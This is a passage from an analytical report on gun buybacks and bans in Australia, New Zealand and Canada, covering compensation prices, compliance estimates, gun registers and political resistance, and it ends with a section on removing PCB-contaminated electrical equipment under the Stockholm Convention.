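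Sceptics had made a similar point earlier. Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran, who both belonged to shooting organisations, fitted a time-series model to deaths up to 1996 and projected it forward. Gun suicides were below the projection, but gun homicides did not differ clearly from it. Because other suicides were also falling, Baker and McPhedran doubted that the law explained even the gun suicide result. Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi used data back to 1915 and tested for sudden changes without specifying a date in advance. They found none that they could link to the reforms.

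These tests could easily miss a moderate effect. Owners gave up their guns over a year, which would bend the trend gradually, but the tests are designed to detect a sharp break. Random variation in a small number of homicides can also hide a real fall. Comparing actual deaths with a projected falling trend makes an effect even harder to show, because the projection leaves fewer deaths for the law to prevent each year.

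In 2010, Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill compared states to try to separate the buyback's effect from national trends. Owners in some states, especially Tasmania, had handed in many more guns per person than owners in others. A national trend, such as better mental-health care or a stronger economy, should not have lowered deaths most where owners handed in the most guns. Leigh and Neill found that gun suicides did fall most in those places. They estimated that the buyback cut the gun suicide rate by almost 80%, with no clear effect on deaths by other means. Their estimate for gun homicides was about as large but much less precise. This study has the best design of the group, but Australia has only eight states and territories, so a few unusual ones can change the result. An 80% fall also seems too large for a scheme that removed a fifth of the guns, although Leigh and Neill thought it had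 nearly halved the number of households with a gun.

The NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* repeats Chapman's finding that Australia had 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the decade after. If mass shootings had continued at the old average rate and were independent of each other, the chance of a ten-year gap would have been about 1 in 1,400. But they may not be independent, since one killer can inspire another. McPhedran and Baker pointed out in 2011 that New Zealand, which still allowed semi-automatic guns, had gone without a mass shooting since 1997. A long gap is less surprising there because New Zealand has far fewer people. Australia's gap ended in 2018, when a man in Western Australia shot six members of his family, and New Zealand's ended in Christchurch in 2019.

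RAND, an American research institute, reviewed these and other studies in 2021. It found the strongest evidence consistent with the claim that the agreement reduced gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but warned that other changes at the time might explain some of the fall. There is fairly good evidence that the agreement reduced gun suicides but still only weak evidence that it reduced homicides overall.

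### New Zealand's price list

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Six days later the government issued an order that reclassified many semi-automatic guns as "military-style", a category that only people with a special licence endorsement could own. This left buyers less than a week to stock up. On 11 April Parliament passed a ban on most semi-automatic guns, along with large magazines and certain parts. David Seymour, then the Act party's only MP, cast the sole vote against it. Owners could surrender banned items from 20 June to 20 December.

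*Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), by New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, describes in unusual detail how a government set prices for guns that owners had to surrender. Prices that are too low encourage owners to hide their guns, while overpaying wastes public money. Police recommended a price for each make and model, much as Australia had done, and hired the accounting firm KPMG to draw up the list. KPMG used each gun's market value just before March 2019, so the ban did not affect the price.

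Assessors then paid a percentage of that value according to the gun's condition: 95% if it was new or nearly new, 70% if it was used but in good working order, and 25% if it was broken or unsafe. They put 58% of guns in the top category and only 2% in the bottom one. Owners may have looked after their guns very well, or assessors may have decided doubtful cases in the owners' favour.

The price list had to account for people trying to profit from it. KPMG noticed that the parts of some guns could be worth more separately than the assembled gun, so an owner might dismantle a rifle and claim for the pieces. Police paid dealers only what their stock had cost them, so dealers who also collected guns had a reason to pass off shop stock as their own. About 20% of dealers handed in personal items at public events before police blocked this.

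Police also kept finding guns they had not priced, and the price list grew from 314 guns in June to 454 in October. An owner who thought his gun was worth at least 30% more than the listed price could pay NZ$138 to have a panel value it. In a survey of 438 people at hand-in events, 78% considered their payment fair, but it did not include owners who stayed away because they thought the price was too low.

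Owners could keep a gun if an approved gunsmith permanently altered it to comply with the law, and police paid up to NZ$300 towards the work. Gunsmiths had altered 2,717 guns by the end of the scheme. Pest controllers, collectors and a few others could apply to keep a banned gun, and police had received 1,750 applications by February 2020. People without a licence could surrender a gun without being prosecuted, but police did not pay them. Guns handed in this way made up nearly 9% of the total.

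Police ran 605 hand-in events, where a machine crushed each gun in three places on the spot. By February 2020 they had counted 61,332 guns handed in or altered. They expected to pay about NZ$120 million in compensation, including for magazines and parts, which averages roughly NZ$1,950 a gun. Running the scheme was likely to cost another NZ$35 million, nearly double the original estimate of NZ$18 million. The Accident Compensation Corporation, the state body that pays for injuries, offered to fund up to NZ$40 million of the compensation because it expected to save NZ$1.76 in claims for every dollar it put in. That estimate depended on how many injuries the scheme would prevent, which nobody knew.

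### Sixty thousand guns out of how many?

The Auditor-General praised how police ran the scheme but could not determine how many owners had complied. New Zealand had once kept a paper register of guns. A review found errors in 66% of its entries, and officials decided it cost more to maintain than it was worth. From 1983 the country licensed owners and stopped registering most guns, so in 2019 police had records only of pistols, military-style semi-automatics and a few other restricted weapons.

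For everything else, they had to guess what share of the country's roughly 1.2 million guns the ban covered. Guessing 5% gives about 55,000 or 60,000 banned guns, depending on the starting total, and guessing 20% gives 240,000.

| Estimate of banned guns | Number | Guns handed in or altered, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, March 2019 | 54,910 | 112% |
| Upper estimate, March 2019 | 172,525 | 36% |
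| Highest, April 2019 | 240,000 | 26% |

The lowest estimate must be too low, since owners handed in or altered more guns than it included. The Office of the Auditor-General reports that police asked the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, a consultancy, whether better data could narrow the range. The institute replied that confidence would stay low even after a large investment. Import records did not use the same categories as the ban, and fitting a larger magazine could turn a legal gun into a banned one, so any count of banned guns could soon be out of date.

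Police had up to 15,037 military-style semi-automatics on file. By February 2020, owners had handed in 10,009 of them, and another 4,211 were going through dealer claims or applications to keep them. Together these made up 95% of the recorded guns, and police were following up the remaining 817 one by one. The records don't explain the whole difference from unrecorded guns, because the owners of the recorded ones had already passed stricter checks and police telephoned them directly. But police could call them only because they had their names. Even this small file was unreliable, as earlier counts of the same guns had come to as few as 13,175.

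Two years later, New Zealand Police reported in *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty* that they had stopped trying to estimate the original number of banned guns. They had held a second buyback from February to May 2021, after Parliament widened the law. They were also preparing a new register, which would open in mid-2023 and fill over five years as owners renewed licences or bought and sold guns. Each entry would tie one gun to one person, and both buyer and seller would have to report a sale. Police had found that the old records sometimes listed the same gun under two owners because nobody had removed it from the seller's file. The 2019 price list became the basis for classifying guns in the new register.

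By 2028 police should know from the gun register how many legal guns New Zealand has and who holds them. If Parliament bans another type, they will know how many guns owners should hand in. The register cannot show how many owners ignored the 2019 ban, because anyone who registered a banned gun now would be admitting a crime. It also depends on owners trusting the state with their details. During the buyback, an unauthorised software change let one gun dealer open 436 people's records, 34 of them in full, with bank details and licence numbers.

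The register has so far survived a change of government. Nicole McKee, a former spokeswoman for licensed gun owners, entered Parliament in 2020 aiming to replace the old Arms Act and became the minister responsible for doing so. Her Arms Act 2026 came into force on 23 September. It moved gun regulation from the police to a separate agency, which should treat licensed owners as "the customer", according to the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026). The act also restricts what the agency may put in the register (New Zealand Government, *Better firearm laws locked and loaded*, 2026). But the Otago Daily Times' *So near but so far from unanimity on firearms reform* quotes an opposition MP, himself a gun owner, who was relieved that the government had kept the register and the controls on semi-automatic rifles.

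New Zealand still lacks good evidence on whether the ban made people safer. In their 2022 report, police cited the numbers of guns seized and imports blocked as encouraging signs, but both also rise when police search harder or smugglers try more often.

### How Australia's stock grew back

The Straits Times' *Australian government says firearms hit a record high in 2025* (2026) reports that Australia had 4,113,735 guns in 2025. If the estimate for 1996 is right, the buyback cut the number of guns from about 3.2 million to 2.55 million. Owners have since added about 1.6 million, well over twice the number they surrendered. The total grew by about 1.7% a year, even though the guns banned in 1996 remained banned.

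The stock of guns grew because the agreement banned only certain types and let licensed owners keep buying the others. An owner could spend the payment for a semi-automatic rifle on a bolt-action one. The formula for a shrinking stock assumes that no new units arrive after the cut-off, which in Australia was true only of the banned types.

The record number of guns makes the failure look worse than it was. Australia's population has grown by about half since 1996, so there are now roughly 15 guns per 100 people, compared with 17 to 18 before the buyback and 14 just after it. Most of the newer guns also fire more slowly than those the government destroyed. However, the 1996 estimate tried to include unregistered guns, while the current figure counts only legal ones, so today's true total is higher.

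Manufacturers have narrowed the gap in firing speed between permitted guns and banned semi-automatics. With a traditional bolt-action rifle, the shooter lifts and turns a handle between shots. With a straight-pull rifle, the shooter only slides the handle back and forth, which is quicker. In a button-release or lever-release gun, the recoil ejects the spent cartridge and the shooter presses a control to load the next. None of these guns is semi-automatic, because the shooter still does part of the reloading by hand. As with bump stocks in the United States, manufacturers designed around a law that defined guns by their mechanism.

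On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Outlook India (2026) reports that they used a Beretta straight-pull rifle and shotguns. The older gunman, whom police shot dead, legally owned six guns, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026). Licensing and registration had not stopped him, and the 1996 ban did not cover straight-pull rifles.

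The growth in legal guns also affects the illegal market. The NSW Government says owners in the state report more than one legal gun stolen a day on average, and cites the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's view that such thefts are the main source of illegal guns.

### New South Wales sets a limit

The NSW parliament passed a new gun law ten days after the Bondi attack. It moves straight-pull, button-release and lever-release guns, along with pump-action rifles, into a more restricted licence category. It also limits recreational hunters to four guns each. Farmers, target shooters and professional pest controllers may keep ten, and some of them may be able to get permission for more. Licensed collectors and dealers have no limit.

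New South Wales estimates that the changes affect up to 274,000 guns, about 24% of those on its register, and about 50,000 licence holders, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway* (2026). That is an average of five or six guns per holder. Because it has a register, the state knows roughly how many guns to expect and whom to write to, unlike Australia in 1996 and New Zealand in 2019.

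A limit on the number of guns, unlike a ban on a type, lets owners choose which guns to give up. An owner with nine guns who must give up five will choose the ones he uses least, and he may pass some on to other people. Graham Park of the Shooters Union Australia told the Young Witness, in *Firearm reform in focus as buybacks announced* (2026), that owners would register surplus guns to relatives with licences, and that the limit had driven many more people to apply for a licence. Park opposes the law and has an interest in saying that it will fail, but his account is plausible. A gun transferred to a relative counts towards the owner's compliance but does not reduce the total number of guns.

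The payments are also cruder than New Zealand's. In the first phase the state pays a flat price for each type of gun, whatever its make or condition:

| Type of gun | Payment |
|---|---|
| Air rifle | A$450 |
| Rimfire rifle (low-powered) | A$600 |
| Single-barrel shotgun | A$650 |
| Double-barrel shotgun or semi-automatic handgun | A$850 |
| Centrefire rifle (higher-powered) or revolver | A$1,000 |

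An owner who hands in at least a kilogram of ammunition with a gun can receive a single extra payment of A$150. A second phase, due in early 2027, will let owners pay a fee to have guns worth A$3,000 or more valued individually, with a maximum payment of A$10,000.

Flat prices mean the state doesn't have to value hundreds of models, and an owner with an old, worn rifle may well get more than it is worth. But the owner of a rifle worth A$2,900 gets only A$1,000 and does not qualify for valuation. Steph Cooke, an opposition MP, complained that the list ignores the enormous variation in condition and value (Grenfell Record, 2026, *Cooke slams NSW firearms buyback as 'betrayal' of licensed owners*). Another opposition MP told a parliamentary hearing that farmers expect to lose thousands of dollars (Spina-Matthews, 2026, *NSW gun buyback could leave gun owners thousands out of pocket*). Owners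 who stand to lose money are the most likely to look for a relative with a licence to take the gun.

The state pays only for legally held guns. The Department of Home Affairs' *National Gun Buyback Scheme* explains that people can surrender illegal guns under a permanent national amnesty, which offers no money. Paying for illegal guns would reward people who had broken the law and might encourage smuggling, but not paying gives the owners of the most worrying guns the least reason to surrender them.

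### Why most states stayed out

The federal government announced the buyback as a national scheme, but by December 2026 only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, the area around Canberra, had joined. Talks with the other states and territories stalled over who would pay and how the scheme would work, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). In 1996 the federal government paid owners with money from the levy, but this time it offered to pay only half the cost in New South Wales.

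Queensland, which has about as many guns as New South Wales, was the first to refuse. Its premier said the scheme cost too much and that he wanted to focus on laws against antisemitism. Victoria, South Australia and the Northern Territory also declined, as The Point's *Public health experts warn Australia's patchwork gun laws put communities at risk* (2026) reports. Western Australia had run its own buyback in 2024, and Tasmania was pursuing a separate scheme.

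The ACT got better terms. The federal government will pay 75% of its compensation and administration costs, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *National partnership delivers ACT firearms buyback & stronger community protections* (2026). This concession will cost the federal government little because the territory has only about 23,000 guns. The two participating jurisdictions together have about 29% of Australia's legal guns.

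### The first month

Owners in New South Wales handed in 1,949 guns in the first month of the buyback, and the state had received applications to surrender another 8,946 (2,158 applications in all), according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The surrendered guns make up 0.7% of the 274,000 affected and less than 0.2% of all guns in the state. Together with the guns in the applications, they make up about 4% of those affected.

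These percentages mostly reflect how many appointments police could offer. Owners must book, and only six police stations took part in November. All of their appointments were booked by the time the scheme opened, according to UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales*. Another 34 stations joined on 1 December, and 146 more are due to join by February, according to Orange City Life's *Thousands of guns to be handed over as buyback starts*. Owners could not book at the later stations until 24 November, according to the Grenfell Record's *Gun buyback program set for Grenfell in 2027* (2026). The first six stations took in about 325 guns each. If all 186 stations matched that, they could collect about 60,000 guns a month, though small country stations will probably collect fewer.

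Owners also do not have to surrender anything yet. The limits already apply to people who want to buy a gun, but not to guns that people already own, and the state is still deciding who may keep more than ten. A target shooter with 14 guns has good reason to wait for the rules before giving up four, and the owner of an expensive gun has good reason to wait for the valuation phase. In both the 1996 and 2019 schemes, police received more guns towards the end.

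The restrictions on buying seem to have had a quicker effect. According to The Point's *The gun buyback can work, NSW shows us how*, dealers' sales in New South Wales fell from about 5,000 guns a month in 2025 to about 2,000 after the law passed, and the number of guns in the state fell for the first time since 2003. The Point belongs to a think tank that supports the law, but the Shooters Union, which opposes it, also reports that dealers have lost 70% to 80% of their business. Applications to buy guns rose sharply in December 2025, the month of the attack, before dropping below their earlier level, so some buyers apparently tried to buy guns before the limit took effect.

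Owners also have a political reason to delay. The conservative opposition has promised to abolish the limits for farmers and target shooters if it wins the state election due in March 2027, about seven months before the buyback is scheduled to close.

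## Canada: a ban in 2020 and an amnesty still running in 2026

Canada's federal government banned many semi-automatic rifles on 1 May 2020 and gave owners a two-year amnesty to dispose of them. It has extended the amnesty four times, and owners will probably have until some point in 2027. Until then they must keep the rifles locked away, and very few are allowed to fire them. Canadian owners waited almost six years for a national programme that would pay them for their guns, whereas New Zealand finished its main buyback nine months after the Christchurch shooting. In 2026 individuals offered the Canadian government about 69,000 guns, but by late November it had not disclosed how many it had collected.

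### A ban without notice

In April 2020 a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia. Within two weeks the cabinet banned about 1,500 makes and models of gun by regulation, without a vote in Parliament. The ban named nine families of gun, including the AR-15 rifle, and covered grenade launchers and very powerful sniper rifles. According to the Canada Gazette (2020), the official journal for new regulations, the government gave no advance notice to avoid a run on the market. The ban interrupted about 1,850 sales that buyers had agreed to but officials had not yet registered. The government later extended the amnesty to those buyers.

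The amnesty protected people who had a firearms licence and owned one of the guns on the day of the ban. The Canada Gazette's *Order Declaring an Amnesty Period (2020)* (2020) allowed them to have the gun deactivated, hand it to the police or export it, and allowed dealers to return stock to the manufacturer. Until then, they had to store it securely and could not use or sell it. People who hunted for food or under Indigenous rights could keep using some of the banned guns until they found a replacement, because the sudden ban had given them no time to buy one.

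The cabinet banned more models in December 2024 and March 2025, bringing the total to over 2,500. The Canada Gazette's *Order Amending Certain Orders Declaring an Amnesty Period* (2026) describes the added guns as having the same technical characteristics as those banned in 2020. So for more than four years, Canadians could lawfully buy rifles that the government later considered just as unsuitable for civilians as those it had already banned. They can still buy the semi-automatic SKS rifle. PolySeSouvient (2026), a gun-control group formed after the 1989 massacre at a Montreal engineering school, calls it the model most often used in recent mass shootings and killings of police officers.

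### The storage option that the government dropped

The government first planned to combine a buyback with grandfathering. Bill C-21, introduced in February 2021, would have let owners keep their banned guns under "non-permissive storage", meaning they could not use, sell or bequeath them. The bill lapsed when the prime minister called an election that year. Gun-control groups had attacked the storage option, and the governing Liberals promised during the campaign to make disposal compulsory.

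Public Safety Canada's *Former Bill C–21* (2022) gives that campaign promise as the reason for the change and cites no finding that stored guns were dangerous. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2023) confirm that the next bill did not include the storage option, so owners would have to sell their guns to the state, deactivate them, surrender them or export them.

Both policies have reasonable arguments behind them. A thief can steal a stored rifle, and its owner can take it out at any time. But storage costs the state little and provokes less resistance, and the ban on transfers would still have shrunk the lawful stock over time. Repeated extensions of the amnesty have kept owners under much the same conditions as the rejected option for over six years.

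### Handguns: a freeze with five months' notice

The 2021 bill would also have let towns and cities restrict how owners stored and transported handguns. The government replaced that proposal with a national freeze on handgun transfers, announced on 30 May 2022. Public Safety Canada's *Former Bill C-21* explains that licensed owners can keep their registered handguns and use them for target shooting and collecting. They cannot sell or give them to other individuals, except a few exempt people such as elite sport shooters. Dealers can still supply the police, film companies and other businesses.

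This time the government put the regulations before Parliament first, so they did not take effect until 21 October, and buyers hurried to the shops. In the first half of 2022, Canada imported about C$26 million worth of pistols and revolvers, about 50% more than a year earlier. That figure covers only one month after the announcement and measures value, so it doesn't show how many handguns people bought in the rush.

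The rush probably increased the total stock only modestly. Canada had about 1.1 million registered handguns in 2020, and the number had grown by an average of about 46,000 a year over the previous decade. If the rush added another 46,000, it increased the stock by about 4%. But the freeze sets no date by which owners must surrender their handguns, so a young buyer may keep his for fifty years.

### Declared, claimed and destroyed

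The government compensated the businesses that sold the banned rifles first. Between November 2024 and April 2025, businesses claimed payment for 12,195 guns and received just over C$22 million, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress update of the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program*. A small pilot for individuals in Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, collected 25 guns against a target of 200, according to a taxpayers' group that wants to scrap the programme and is quoted in Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026).

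The national programme for individuals accepted declarations from 19 January to 31 March 2026. Owners had to list their banned guns online or by post, wait for officials to approve the declaration and then book an appointment to hand in the guns. The government set aside a total of C$248.6 million to compensate individuals and businesses. Public Safety Canada said in *Government of Canada opens the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* (2026) that it would process declarations mainly first-come, first-served while funds lasted.

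Officials had budgeted for 136,000 guns from individuals. Businesses had received about C$1,800 per gun on average, and at that rate 136,000 guns would have used up almost the whole fund, leaving little for further claims by businesses. Owners therefore had some reason to fear that the money would run out, although far fewer came forward than officials had budgeted for.

Individuals had declared 68,793 guns by 9 June, and wanted to deactivate 1,281 of them and give up the rest, according to a government answer to Parliament reported in Juno News' *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock*. Businesses claimed payment for another 61,900 in a second phase that closed on 4 June. Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) then gave a total of over 142,000 guns "declared, collected, or destroyed".

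That total includes the 68,000 guns that individuals had declared, the 12,000 that the state had destroyed after the first business phase, and the 61,900 in the second business phase. Confirmed destructions made up only about 8% of it. Individuals could withdraw a declaration at any time before they handed in the gun.

The government has not published a final figure. On 18 November it told Parliament that it would report results when the programme ended, according to Gunn Reid's article *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected* for Rebel News, a conservative outlet that opposes the buyback. PolySeSouvient, on the opposite side of the debate, also complains that nobody knows how many guns the state recovered, and says the programme ended in October.

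Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* found that amount in a federal disclosure, listed as a single entry for payments to individuals. At about C$1,800 a gun, that would have paid for roughly 32,000 guns, a little under half of those declared. The actual number could be quite different, because the entry does not give the period it covers and individuals may have received a different average price.

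### The register that Parliament abolished

Most gun owners in Canada need a licence but have to register only certain guns, mainly handguns and rifles the law classes as restricted. In 1995 Parliament extended registration to ordinary rifles and shotguns. This long-gun register cost far more than the government forecast, and many rural owners resented it. A Conservative government abolished it in 2012 and had most of the records destroyed. Quebec went to court to keep its residents' records, lost in 2015 and later set up a provincial register.

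As a result, the federal government had records of only some of the guns it banned in 2020. It knew of about 90,000 restricted ones, and the Canada Gazette put the rest at "an unknown number". Estimates of the total have varied widely since then, partly because the later bans added more models:

| Estimate of banned guns | Number | Declared by individuals, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Government budget for individuals | 136,000 | 51% |
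| Government estimate for individuals, given to Parliament | 166,555 | 41% |
| Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, an owners' group | over 2 million | about 3% |

The coalition opposes the ban and benefits from a high estimate, because it makes the programme look both unpopular and short of money. But the government's own figures are also hard to reconcile. It told Parliament that individuals and businesses together held about 180,000 banned guns before the programme began. Subtracting its estimate of 166,555 for individuals leaves about 13,400 for businesses, yet businesses later claimed payment for 74,073. If officials could underestimate the stock of licensed dealers by a factor of five, they may have underestimated private owners' guns too. If the true number for individuals is twice the official estimate, they declared only about 21% of their banned guns.

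The high number of business claims is easier to explain, because dealers cannot sell banned rifles and have no other use for them, so they welcome any payment.

### Provinces and police forces that refused

Canada's Parliament makes the criminal law, but the provinces are responsible for most policing. To collect guns across the country, the federal government therefore needs the provinces' help or has to send its own people. Global News reported that Alberta, Ontario, New Brunswick, Saskatchewan and Manitoba had refused to administer the programme.

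Alberta and Saskatchewan went furthest by passing laws that obstruct federal collection. Their residents had nevertheless declared 8,589 guns by the end of March, according to the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026). PolySeSouvient reports that the programme never collected these guns, so owners who wanted to hand them in could not. The group and its allies say they are prepared to take both provinces to court, according to Western Standard's *Anti-gun advocates give Carney a failing grade*.

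Political opposition may also have discouraged people from declaring guns. Albertans declared 7,334, fewer than half the 15,600 declared in neighbouring British Columbia, which has only a slightly larger population. Most owners of the newly banned restricted guns lived in Alberta and two other provinces, so a lack of guns does not explain the difference. But Albertans might have been just as reluctant if their government had stayed neutral. Ontario also refused to help, yet its residents declared 27,487 guns, the most of any province.

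Elsewhere, the shortage was of police forces willing to receive guns. Gunn Reid lists the five partners that signed agreements and the most guns each would accept:

| Partner | Maximum number of guns |
|---|---|
| Province of Quebec | 10,008 |
| Winnipeg police | 1,373 |
| Waterloo police (Ontario) | 910 |
| Halifax | 444 |
| Cape Breton | 101 |

Quebec agreed to take slightly more guns than its residents had declared. The other four could accept 2,828 guns in total, while owners outside Quebec, Alberta and Saskatchewan had declared about 50,000. Most of those owners had to rely on the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force, or on mobile collection units. After the government amended the amnesty in June 2026, the programme could also legally let people in remote places send their guns by licensed carrier.

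All this made collection expensive. About C$494 million of the programme's C$742.5 million budget is for everything except compensation, or about two dollars for each dollar budgeted for compensation. New Zealand expected to spend less than a third as much on running its buyback as on compensation. The Canadian figures are budgets, and the government has not said how much it has spent.

### Waiting for the Supreme Court

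Gun owners challenged the 2020 ban soon after it took effect, arguing that the cabinet had exceeded its powers under the Criminal Code by banning guns that licensed owners had used for hunting and sport. The Federal Court rejected their case in October 2023, as did the Federal Court of Appeal in April 2025. On 19 March 2026, twelve days before the deadline for declarations, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear an appeal. As in the American bump-stock case, the dispute is about what the executive may do on its own authority, so Parliament could still pass a similar ban if the government lost.

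The court's decision gave owners a strong reason to keep their guns, since the state cannot return a rifle it has destroyed. In *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (Wilson, 2026), the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights urged people who had already declared guns to withdraw before collection. It cited a programme rule that owners who withdraw also withdraw their consent for officials to use the information they gave. This rule made declaring less risky, but it may prevent the state from using withdrawn declarations to find the remaining guns.

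When the coalition made this appeal in late March, it put the number declared at 51,000. The final count on 31 March was over 67,000, so many people signed up in the last days of the window even though they could have known about the Supreme Court case. It is not known how many of them later withdrew.

In June the government extended the amnesty until 90 days after the last appeal ends, which it expects in 2027. The extension also covers the bans of 2024 and 2025, although the appeals concern only the 2020 ban. Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree said he had acted out of respect for the court and for gun owners, according to INsauga's *Feds extend gun amnesty while Supreme Court case plays out in Canada*. PolySeSouvient objected, in *Amnesty Extension for Thousands of Prohibited Assault-Style Firearms Undermines Public Safety* (2026), that two courts had already upheld the ban and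 that another appeal should not keep such weapons in private hands. The minister's position is easier to defend than the earlier delays, since Americans who obeyed the bump-stock rule destroyed their property before the rule was struck down.

By contrast, the earlier extensions mostly gave the government time to build a programme it had promised in 2020. Western Standard's *Less than half of banned ‘assault style’ firearms declared* lists the deadlines as April 2022, October 2023, October 2025 and October 2026. The first three fell before individuals across the country could apply for payment. If owners had handed in the same 68,793 guns by the original deadline, the public would have avoided roughly 275,000 unit-years of exposure by mid-2026, counting one for each year a gun stayed with its owner. Each of those years was probably less dangerous than a year of normal use, because most owners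 could not legally take their guns out to shoot.

The delay also changed what owners could reasonably expect, because those who ignored the first three deadlines lost nothing by it. Owners who obeyed the law had property they could neither use nor sell, and nobody had paid them for it. It is hard to know how many would have come forward in 2022, but six years of postponements gave opponents ample time to organise.

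### When payment ends before the duty to surrender

The June extension did not reopen the compensation programme. If the Supreme Court upholds the ban, owners who did not declare their guns by March 2026 will have to deactivate them at their own expense, export them or hand them to the police without compensation. Dhaliwal (2026) reports in *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* that Rod Giltaca, the coalition's president, accuses the government of abandoning its promise to compensate owners.

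The government replies that it gave everyone a chance to be paid. Public Safety Canada had warned that the programme was the only opportunity for compensation, and it promises to pay everyone who declared a gun once officials have validated it. According to Rebel News, when a reporter asked Anandasangaree in October about owners who still had their guns, he answered that eligible owners would get compensation.

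This is a fair answer to an owner who ignored the programme. It is less convincing for someone who wanted to know whether the ban was lawful before giving up his rifle, because he had to decide within twelve days of the court agreeing to hear the case. It is also little help to people in Alberta and Saskatchewan who declared their guns on time, because nobody will collect those guns and officials therefore cannot validate them.

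After the amnesty ends, the Registrar of Firearms will write to licence holders who still have a registered banned gun and pass their details to the local police if they do nothing. The registrar has no list of who owns the unregistered banned guns. Those owners will get no money for handing in their guns after the amnesty, and the police will have few ways to identify them.

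## PCBs: registering and removing contaminated electrical equipment by a fixed date

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are toxic, oily chemicals that manufacturers once used to insulate and cool electrical equipment. Most industrial countries stopped making them in the 1970s and 1980s but let owners keep equipment that already contained them. An international treaty later set a goal of taking this equipment out of use by 2025 and dealing safely with the waste by 2028. The equipment's owners are mostly power companies and large factories, which are much easier to find than owners of unregistered rifles in Canada. A few countries have removed almost all their PCBs, but most were not on track to meet the 2028 date.

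### Why the equipment outlived the ban

A PCB molecule has two linked carbon rings with up to ten chlorine atoms attached. PCBs withstand heat, conduct electricity poorly and hardly break down, as *Tailorable Nanoparticles for Magnetic Water Cleaning of Polychlorinated Biphenyls* explains. Manufacturers therefore used them in transformers, which change the voltage of a current, and capacitors, which store electric charge, to make both less likely to explode. They also added PCBs to paints, sealants and copy paper.

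*Persistent Problem* (Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022) puts total PCB production between 1930 and 1993 at about 1.3 million tonnes. The American company Monsanto made more than half of it, and recognised in the 1930s that PCBs were toxic. Because PCBs are stable, they stay in the environment for decades and build up in animal fat. In the 1960s and 1970s researchers found them in wildlife, first in the Baltic Sea. PCBs can cause cancer, and children exposed in the womb are more likely to have learning and behavioural problems.

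Canada banned new uses of PCBs in 1977, the United States adopted its ban in 1979, and Czechoslovakia stopped production in 1984. These governments left existing equipment alone at first. A sealed transformer can run for decades and releases little PCB until it leaks, catches fire or is scrapped carelessly.

### A treaty date, a binding deadline and no deadline

Governments signed the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, in 2001. It now has 185 parties, including the European Union. Its Annex A ranks PCB equipment by concentration and volume:

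| PCB concentration | Volume | What governments must do by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Above 5 litres | Make "determined efforts" to identify, label and remove it |
| Above 0.05% | Above 5 litres | The same, as a lower priority |
| Above 0.005% | Above 0.05 litres | "Endeavour" to identify and remove it |

By 2028, governments must also make determined efforts to manage PCB liquids and contaminated equipment safely, which usually means destroying the PCBs at high temperature. Because the treaty requires only effort towards these goals, a government that misses both dates has not necessarily broken it. The ban on trade is stricter, as parties must ensure that nobody exports or imports the listed equipment except for safe disposal. This stops owners in rich countries from selling old transformers to buyers in poor countries.

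A 1996 European Union directive required member states to list equipment holding more than 5 litres of PCBs and dispose of it by the end of 2010. Transformers with a PCB concentration between 0.005% and 0.05% could stay in use until they wore out. In 2019 the EU ended this exemption and set a deadline of 31 December 2025 for removing all remaining electrical equipment above 0.005% and 50 millilitres, according to the European Commission's *Polychlorinated biphenyls and polychlorinated terphenyls (PCBs/PCTs)*. The EU deadline is binding, whereas other parties only have to "endeavour" to remove such equipment.

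The United States has not ratified the Convention because, the State Department says, it lacks the authority to carry out every provision, according to The Hill's *Nations lag on global commitments to eliminate hazardous PCB compounds*. American law bans PCBs except in "totally enclosed" uses or where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorises them, and sets no date for these uses to end. Owners had to register their PCB transformers by 28 December 1998 and could not lawfully use an unregistered one. They must still register any PCB transformer they discover later.

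Letting owners use PCB equipment with no end date also has continuing costs. EPA's *PCBs, Consolidated Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* estimates that businesses and other organisations spend about $38 million a year on paperwork under the PCB rules. Part of that spending is for paperwork on waste and clean-up, but owners must also keep inspection records for as long as they run a PCB transformer.

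### Removing the worst equipment first

Melymuk and colleagues compared how the stock had changed in Czechia, the United States and Toronto. They estimated the weight of pure PCBs as well as the number of items or sites:

| Place and period | Change in number | Change in pure PCBs |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia, 2005 to 2016 | 15% fewer items | down about 99% |
| United States, 2006 to 2020 | 20% fewer registered transformers | down about 3% |
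| Toronto, 2006 to 2016 | 98% fewer sites | down more than 99% |

The United States did slightly better than Czechia by number alone, but Czechia concentrated on the equipment with the most PCBs. The liquid in a transformer designed for PCBs is roughly 60% PCB, whereas mineral oil that picked up traces during servicing may contain 0.025%, or 2,400 times less. Removing the transformers designed for PCBs can therefore eliminate most of the danger, even if thousands of slightly contaminated ones keep running.

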